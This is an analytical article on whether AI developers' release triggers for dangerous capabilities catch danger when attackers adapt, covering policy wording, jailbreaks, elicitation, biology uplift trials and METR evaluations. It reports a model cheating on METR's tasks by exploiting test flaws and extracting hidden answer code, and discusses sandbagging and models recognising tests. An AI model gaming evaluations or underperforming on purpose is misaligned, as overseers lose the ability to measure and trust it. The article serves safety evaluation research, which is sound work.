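# How reliably release triggers for dangerous AI capability and misuse work when attackers adapt

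## How release triggers work and how they can miss

A release trigger is a rule under which an AI developer restricts a model, delays it or adds stronger protections once tests or events show that it is too dangerous to release as planned. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models in the world, each publish a policy that consists largely of such rules. The rules address large-scale harms from biological and chemical weapons, attacks on important computer systems, and AI research that speeds up beyond anyone's control. Their main appeal is that a developer writes them before the model exists, when no launch date or revenue depends on the decision.

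Release triggers are of two kinds. A capability trigger restricts, delays or adds safeguards to a model once its developer judges that the model has a named dangerous capability. A misuse trigger restricts, delays or withdraws a model once its safeguards prove too weak or the developer observes abuse. Safeguards are measures that keep users from a model's dangerous abilities: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them), access rules that reserve certain functions for vetted customers, and monitoring.

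Rules of this form are called if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will first take certain precautions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December.

A trigger is useful only if it fires when it should. Attackers have good reason to look for whatever the tests missed, and they can keep looking long after testing ends.

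### From a written threshold to a restricted model

Every capability trigger starts from a capability threshold, the written description of the dangerous capability at which the policy requires action. The threshold describes what people could do with the model in the real world. For example, it might be that a person with an undergraduate science degree could use the model's help to make and use a weapon capable of mass killing. Testers can't check that directly without committing the crime, so they choose tasks that stand in for it, such as exam questions about laboratory work, planning exercises or break-ins on practice networks. In some trials, one group of volunteers works with the model and another works without it. This lets testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other means they have.

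A single question does not show a model's full ability, so testers use elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing time or further training. They often test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. The tests produce one score or, more often, several. Some developers also set an alert threshold, a test score below the capability threshold, to warn them before the model reaches the capability threshold.

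Someone then has to decide what the scores mean, so a trigger is less automatic than the word suggests. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Its specialists draft a risk report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, are told promptly afterwards. They must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same risk anyway.

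Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests it specified in advance. The company dropped that requirement in October 2024, on the grounds that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This is sensible in a field where tests become outdated within months, but it also means that an outsider who knows a model's score still cannot tell whether the trigger should have fired. The company finds this judgement difficult too. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

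Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such a judgement. Its part on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight claims rather than on a single measurement crossing a threshold. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations, the company says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

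OpenAI splits the judgement across several stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A finding can come some time after the first evidence. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had "preliminary evidence" on 18 August 2026 that its coming model Astra might meet a threshold, and it announced the finding itself two weeks later.

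The last step is to restrict the model. A developer can hold it back, offer it only to vetted customers, put classifiers in front of it, or tighten security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A misuse trigger works in the same way, but its threshold is a standard that the safeguards must meet, and its main test is red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teamers look for a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak that works on a single question may matter little, but a universal jailbreak, which is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, gives its user something close to the helpful-only model. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely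 to gain access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft of the weights. Misuse triggers can also fire later, when the developer detects abuse among its own customers, but by then the attackers have already got what they wanted from the model.

### The wording of three policies

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, but its wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still applied the Critical threshold in September. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The table summarizes the thresholds that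 bear on misuse.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
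| Biology and chemistry, higher threshold | A substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists, enough for a well-funded team to develop a novel weapon | Critical: help for experts towards a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the whole engineering cycle without a person | None |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: removal of the bottlenecks to large-scale operations. Critical: unknown flaws found and exploited across many well-protected systems without a person | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

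The cell under Anthropic is empty because the company's table has no row for cyberattacks. It covers weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. Where a company has written no threshold, no trigger can fire, whatever the tests find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, describes the Critical cyber level more plainly as the point where a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step.

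All three developers use terms that require judgement, such as "significant", "meaningful" and "severe". OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The baseline against which a model's help is measured matters at least as much as these terms. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year keeps the standard from drifting. Without one, developers could compare each new model only with the previous one, find a small increase each time, and never reach the threshold. The drawback is that a rule with a fixed year can be triggered by help that people can now get from several other sources.

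The developers differ most on what they require once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires them during development as well. Google DeepMind requires a company governance body to approve a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. Anthropic used to promise something similar in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

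Anthropic rewrote that commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. For models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must still delay, but only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

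GovAI thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change matters for reliability because a finding that a model has crossed a threshold no longer automatically leads to a restriction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

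For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those it first introduced as ASL-3 (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards). It recommends that the industry standard be a strong case that users cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around the safeguards by jailbreaking. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but declines to give "guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It does not define "reliably" as a number of attempts, hours or dollars.

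### Hits, misses and false alarms

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and uses its responses, including refusals, to revise the method until it works or the budget runs out. In much safety testing, a tester instead runs a fixed list of known jailbreaks against a model, the safeguards block nearly all of them, and the developer reports the percentage. That figure measures only how well the safeguards block old attacks that nobody revises when they fail.

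How far an attacker gets depends on the attack budget, meaning the attempts, money, time, skill and access the attacker has available. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which gives it one measure of what a few hundred motivated people can do. In a February 2026 goal recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company said it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than such methods can simulate, up to state-sponsored teams. It set out to build an internal method at least as good as all the bounty hunters combined. It declared the goal met that October, though the goal did not require matching a state-sponsored team.

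Put a trigger that either fires or stays silent together with a danger that is either present or absent, and four outcomes follow.

| | Attackers could obtain the harm | Attackers could not obtain the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | Hit | False alarm |
| The trigger stays silent | Missed trigger | Correct silence |

A release trigger produces a false negative, or miss, when it does not fire even though attackers could cause the harm it was written to catch, and a false positive, or false alarm, when it fires but the danger is absent.

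A trigger misses if it does not fire at one test and an attacker with no more than a stated budget could use the model to cause the harm in question before the next test. The definition limits both budget and time because somebody with unlimited money and a century could misuse almost anything, and every trigger that did not fire would then count as a miss. The same result can be correct for a hobbyist with a free weekend and a miss for a funded team with five months. Evidence therefore can't support or refute a claim that a trigger is reliable unless the person making it specifies the attacker.

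The policies supply part of what the definition needs. Anthropic describes the attacker at its lower weapons threshold as someone with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree, and the attacker at the higher one as a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. These descriptions cover skill and money but not the number of attempts. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model, so the period an attacker has with a model before Anthropic formally reconsiders it may be as long as six months.

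Whether a trigger has missed depends on what attackers could do with the model, whether or not anyone did it. If a model would have given a terrorist group the help it needed, the trigger missed even if no such group tried to use it. Counting only completed disasters would make a trigger look reliable when it had just been lucky.

Two different rates can express how often a trigger misses, and developers, critics and the public easily misunderstand one another when they confuse the two. Suppose a developer has 100 releases, 10 of them dangerous given the stated attacker. Its trigger catches 8 of the 10 and raises a false alarm on 9 of the other 90. The miss rate is 20 per cent, because the trigger misses 2 of the 10 dangerous releases. But the trigger does not flag 83 releases in all, and only 2 of those are dangerous, so the developer can also truthfully claim that almost 98 per cent of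 unflagged releases are not dangerous.

If the models improve until 50 of the next 100 are dangerous, and the tests are exactly as good as before, the trigger catches 40 dangerous models and misses 10. It also correctly does not fire for 45 safe models. Of the 55 models for which it does not fire, 10 are therefore dangerous, or 18 per cent, up from about 2 per cent. The lack of a trigger has become worse evidence of safety because dangerous models have become more common. A long record of the trigger not firing for weak models is therefore a poor guide to whether the next model that does not set it off is safe. Even the 18 per cent figure is optimistic, because it assumes that attackers have learned nothing.

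### Why the truth is seldom observed

The figures in that example are invented because nobody has real ones. Filling in the four boxes would require knowing, for each release, whether attackers could have caused the harm, which is very hard to find out.

When a trigger fires, the restriction removes the evidence of whether it was needed. Attackers never get free use of the model, so the model does no harm whether the trigger was right or a false alarm. Banks have the same problem, since a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

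When a trigger does not fire and no harm is seen, the outcome is equally consistent with a correct result, a miss that nobody exploited, and a miss that somebody is exploiting secretly. A group that has found a universal jailbreak gains nothing by publishing it. The harms at issue are also rare and slow to develop, and if one occurred, investigators would still have to show that it would not have happened without the model.

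A release trigger can also be hard to apply when no attacker is hiding anything. Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves no attacker, and the company holds all the data. One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to progress at twice their former pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In August the company estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, an outside evaluator, then reviewed the question with access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

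According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged in its investor prospectus that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it happened. So even with the records open to them, two groups of specialists could not say for certain whether a trigger had missed in July, and the records for weapons and cyberattacks are much sparser.

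The available evidence is indirect. Some researchers attack a released model and report how far they got, while others retest it with better methods and find more than its developer did. One success within the stated budget, with a consequence that matters, proves that attackers could have done it, but even a hundred failed attempts don't rule out that a different attack would work.

### Two arguments for release

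When a trigger stays silent and a model goes out, the developer is relying on one of two arguments, or on both. The first holds that the model lacks the dangerous capability:

1. The tasks in the test measure the danger that the threshold describes.
2. The testers draw out as much of the model's ability as attackers can.
3. The model does not hold back during the test.
4. The testers ran enough trials for the score to be trustworthy.

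If all four premises hold and the score is low, attackers will not get the harm from this model. The second argument grants that the model may have the capability and holds that users cannot reach it:

5. The safeguards hold against attackers who adapt.
6. Harmful use looks harmful enough for the safeguards to recognise it.

Premise 1 can fail in either direction. A model may score well on a written exam about laboratory work but be no use to someone doing the work, so the trigger raises a false alarm. A model may also score badly and still give a competent team the one piece of advice they lacked, so the trigger misses a real danger.

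Premise 2 introduces the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what testers drew out of a model and what someone else could. Even basic techniques can create a gap if testers leave them out. Reviewing the first year of its policy in 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The 2024 revision also replaced a fixed rule for how much effort testers must make (one per cent of computing power, in one example) with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. That is the right target, but it requires testers to know what adversaries will think of.

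A failure of premise 3 is usually called sandbagging, which means that a model scores below its real ability on a test. Someone who wants the model to pass may have trained it to do this. The model may also do it as a deliberate strategy of its own, which is a stranger possibility and one that extra effort by honest testers does not automatically rule out.

Premise 4 is more about the number of tries than about intention. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will probably fail every try in an evaluation of fifty, but an attacker with the budget for five thousand will almost certainly see it succeed.

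Premises 5 and 6 look alike but fail in different ways. Premise 5 fails when an attacker finds a form of an openly forbidden request that gets through. Premise 6 can fail even when a classifier works exactly as designed, because the attacker divides the work into requests that a chemist, a student or a system administrator might ordinarily make.

The capability argument holds only if all four of its premises are true. If each were true 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be true together only about 66% of the time. In the other 34% of cases, the developer would be wrong to think it knows what the model can do. A badly tested model may still be harmless, in which case the trigger is right not to fire, but only by luck. The 66% is therefore not the share of releases that are safe.

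The capability argument and the safeguards argument can fail together. Under an if-then policy, a finding of dangerous capability triggers the strongest safeguards, so a developer who wrongly concludes that a model lacks the capability has less reason to apply them. Treating the two arguments as independent, so that a tenfold reduction in risk from each gives a hundredfold reduction from both, could therefore overstate the protection. OpenAI describes its protections in a similar way, as layers of which others still help when one fails. The two arguments support each other best when a developer applies strong safeguards before it is sure that it needs them.

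### Three awkward cases

Any definition of a missed trigger should survive a few cases for which nobody designed it. All three that follow are hypothetical.

In the first, a red team gets around a model's safeguards and obtains detailed technical help with a dangerous task, but several other models, free to download, give the same help to anyone who asks. The safeguards have failed, but whether a trigger has missed depends on the baseline in the rule. If the rule covers only harm beyond what people can already do, the bypass adds nothing and the trigger should not have fired. If the baseline is the tools of 2021, the model does enable the harm that the rule was written to catch, so the trigger has missed, as the other developers' triggers would have under the same rule. The present-day baseline is better for estimating how much harm one release adds, but if every developer uses it, each can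 justify its own release by pointing to the others. Anthropic partly addresses this. If it relies on such reasoning while the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it commits to acknowledging this and analysing the competition in its risk report. The comparison also requires that the other models give all of the same help, because they may provide nine steps out of ten and omit the only hard one.

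In the second case, a developer tests a model carefully, finds that it cannot carry out a long cyberattack and releases it. Four months later, a programmer publishes a tool that lets the model keep notes, run several copies of itself and check its own work, and with this tool the model can carry out the attack. The testers were right about the model on the day they tested it, but the trigger still missed if building or obtaining the tool was within the stated budget and the next test was not yet due. The definition covers the whole period for which the developer relies on the result, because people also attack the model between tests. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this with alert thresholds, which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of evaluations. If the tool arrives after the next test was due, the fault lies with that later test or with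 the developer who skipped it. If the model's weights are public, a later test can still reveal the danger, but the developer can no longer recall the copies, so the first test has to account for every tool that anyone will ever build.

In the third case, a developer's staff notice during testing that a model is alarmingly good at something the policy does not mention, so no threshold covers it. The company nevertheless offers the model only to a few vetted partners. Attackers never get access, and the outcome is as good as any trigger could have produced. The case should not count as a hit, because no trigger fired and counting it would credit the rule for the staff's prudence. It shows a gap in the policy's coverage. If a relevant threshold had existed and the trigger had not fired, the rule would have failed, even though the staff made up for it by intervening on their own.

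Anthropic expressly keeps this freedom and says it would strongly consider a pause even where its commitments do not call for one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described one delay to the training of a new model as proactive and not prompted by an incident. But this freedom also leaves the decision to whoever is chief executive at the time, under whatever commercial pressure then applies, and written triggers were supposed to improve on that situation.

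## Whether the test tasks measure the danger

The capability argument for releasing a model starts from the premise that the test tasks measure the danger named in the threshold. Psychologists call the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure its construct validity. A driving test held entirely on paper has poor construct validity, however carefully the examiners mark it. The makers of most tests can check validity by comparing scores with later performance on the real task, but nobody can do this for a test of how much a model would help someone commit mass killing.

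*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a cybersecurity example of how easily a task can end up measuring something other than the intended ability. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can discover unknown flaws in software. They give it a program with a flaw, and the model passes if it uses the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the flaw appeared in the training data, the model may remember the solution. If the flaw is more recent, the model can look it up online, so the score measures how well it exploits flaws that other people found. Cutting the internet connection prevents this but takes away something that almost every real attacker has.

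They advise testers to settle first who will use the result, then which attackers and scenarios matter, then which abilities those attackers lack, and only then the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. A good threshold is convenient to measure and corresponds strongly to the threat, and experts can agree from the results whether the model has passed it. In biology, expert agreement has been the hardest of these to get.

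### Four kinds of test

Knowledge tests are the quickest. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions about practical problems in virology, some with images. An expert wrote each question, so the problem is already described in the right technical terms. A novice alone with a failed experiment has to describe the problem without help, and then has to notice if the model's answer is wrong.

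In agent tasks, the model does a longer job, such as designing a laboratory workflow from start to finish, and graders score the result. These tasks test planning and persistence as well as recall. They don't test whether a person could carry out the plan or handle what goes wrong in the lab.

In expert red-teaming, unlike the attacks on safeguards described earlier, specialists question the model for hours or days, often in a helpful-only version, and judge how much it would help someone build a weapon. They can spot plausible but useless advice that an answer key would miss. However, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports of such exercises rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with a search engine. The exercises also tend to stop once harmful content appears, before anyone asks whether a user could act on it.

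Human uplift trials provide the missing baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Dividing the score of people with the model by the score of people alone gives an uplift ratio, where 1 means that the model added nothing. If nobody succeeds alone but some succeed with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning, because the model has helped people do something they couldn't do without it. But volunteers in a trial still do a harmless substitute task, for a limited time, and they don't have to hide what they are doing.

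### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives the biological results behind its lower weapons threshold. The table covers models with Anthropic's stronger ASL-3 safeguards and weaker models with only baseline protection. If several models in a class were given a test, or the main one was not, Anthropic used the highest score in the class.

| Test | Models with ASL-3 safeguards | Models with baseline safeguards | Point of comparison |
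|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice virology questions | 48% | 40% | Human experts: 22% |
| Two sets of long virology tasks for agents | 0.89 and 0.91 | 0.76 and 0.64 | Anthropic's threshold: 0.8 |
| Expert red-teaming | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors remain | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | None |
| Two-day trial in which volunteers planned how to acquire a bioweapon | 2.53 times the control group's score | 1.70 times | Anthropic's threshold: 2.8 times |

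A trigger tied to the agent tasks would have fired for the stronger class, but one tied to the planning trial would not have. The trial result is also uncertain, because the threshold of 2.8 lies within its margin of error. Volunteers who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, give or take 13 points, against 25 per cent for the control group. If the control group's score is treated as exact, that is an uplift of between 2.0 and 3.0. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

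Models now do so well on the virology questions that the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, a problem testers call saturation. Even the models that Anthropic considers safe with baseline protection score almost twice as high as human experts. Outperforming experts once seemed a natural reason for alarm, but models in both columns now do so, and Anthropic reports the score only to track the trend.

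Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It says real harm is hard to estimate from the scores because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, its tasks only stand in for the dangerous ones, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and can't easily get from text.

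In this zone, a rule that fires unless the developer can show low risk will fire, possibly as a false alarm, while a rule that fires only if the developer can show high risk will not, and may miss a real danger. Anthropic took the first approach at its lower weapons threshold and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The same doubt now applies to the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This time, uncertainty did not set off the trigger. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and objected that most of the case depended on the model's failures in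 sessions with human testers. Those sessions may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, hoping it would settle some of this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

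The volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

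The researchers' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). No single task showed a statistically significant difference in the full group, although the people with models did better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without.

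Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, though they estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that the models helped. Completion was also higher among the people with models at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

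### How much the null result rules out

A null result can mean that there was no effect or that the trial was too small to find one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

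The trial does give evidence against a very large effect. For results like this one, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers name in advance the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold uplift, and check whether the data exclude it. The 95 per cent interval for the trial's main comparison has an upper limit of 2.62, so a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely for novices like these with these models and this much time.

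Whether that is reassuring depends on the smallest effect one cares about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anthropic holds that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority. For anyone who shares that view, an interval that still includes a doubling is not very reassuring.

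The volunteers resemble the attacker at the lower weapons threshold fairly well, since most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences. But they had at most 156 hours, and the researchers barred them from studying the subject at home. The volunteers with models had got further than the others when time ran out, and some might have finished with another two months. The trial offers no direct evidence about the funded team of specialists described in the higher threshold. Trained scientists know which questions to ask and can discard a bad answer, so they may gain more from the same model than novices do.

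The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave the volunteers wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The volunteers therefore struggled partly because of the models' errors, not only their own lack of skill, and developers keep making models more accurate. Hong and colleagues note that more specialised systems have already reduced such errors, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

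The trial was also easier than a real attack because the laboratory was ready and stocked, and the volunteers never had to join the separate tasks into one project. Real attackers would probably succeed less often than these volunteers did, with or without a model. But the model could still help real attackers more than it helped the volunteers, because it might help most with buying supplies and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

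A second experiment from the same period had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also outperformed experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. Ten people produced most of the written answers, but an effect of that size is hard to dismiss.

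The two results are compatible if language models help much more with the thinking than with the laboratory work. They are a fairly direct warning about construct validity, because a developer who had run only the computer tasks would have expected far more help than Hong and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. Practice may narrow that gap without a new model release.

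Some researchers think that safety tests rely too heavily on the difficulty of laboratory work as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments can create a false sense of security when they count on the need for tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The laboratory trial partly supports them, because more than half of the people without models managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks, so one successful amateur chemist is weak evidence that the barrier in biology is low.

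### One model with three time horizons

Tests of autonomy, the ability to do long tasks without supervision, avoid the problem of volunteers because the model does the work itself. They have other problems, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

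GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits flaws in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical trigger that restricts any model with an estimate above 50 hours.

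| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Silent |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | — | Fires |

The model and its answers are the same in each row. With the trigger set at 100 hours, discarding the attempts would also keep it from firing, so one scoring decision can affect the result more than everything else in the evaluation.

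Each way of scoring cheating has a flaw. METR normally counts it as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether a company could hand its research to the model and trust the results. But a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

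The right scoring rule depends on the danger being tested. If the threshold concerns automated research, finding the answer in hidden code is no evidence of research ability. If it concerns a model that breaks out of the limits set for it, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is close to the behaviour the test should detect. Setting the scoring rule in advance, as Gekker and colleagues would recommend, at least stops anyone from choosing the rule that gives the convenient answer. But METR had a standard rule and still did not trust the number it produced. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

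METR eventually set all three estimates aside. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on figures from the company whose model was being assessed. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published account, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

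Surveying the people who use a model is another way to assess it when tests are unreliable. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed some of its staff, who estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

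### Quick tests and slow trials

Despite these weaknesses, developers still rely on proxy tests, tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, mainly because they are fast. A developer can run them on every model, including one still in training, and compare the scores with those of earlier models. The tests are also more informative when a model fails than when it passes, because a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it. For years, developers could use poor scores to help rule out danger. That argument weakened in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

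Proxies are not always cheaper than laboratory trials. A METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial put the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can reuse a set of questions on later models, but it loses much of its value once models outscore the experts, often within months.

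Uplift trials measure the danger more directly, because they test what people manage to do. The usual objection is that they finish too late. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the laboratory trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Anthropic also objects that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

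The METR post accepts this and proposes running trials about every six months, independent of any launch, to check whether developers are still interpreting the quick tests correctly. If a trial showed more danger than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. This works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the release can be reversed, which excludes models with public weights.

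Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with scores on ordinary tests. Researchers would then predict each new model's uplift from its scores and save the expensive trials for spot checks and alarming predictions. They would have little data to work from at present. Their review lists nine public studies, which use different tasks and grading methods, and four of them give no sample size. Saturation would also spoil the predictions, because two models with nearly full marks on every test would get nearly the same forecast even if one of them helped people far more.

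## Whether testers draw out as much ability as attackers can

A test with the right tasks can still give too low a score, because the result also depends on how the testers run the model. ARC-AGI-3, a harmless test, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal while playing. People can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's flagship model on it in two ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7 per cent for one and 99.9 per cent for the other.

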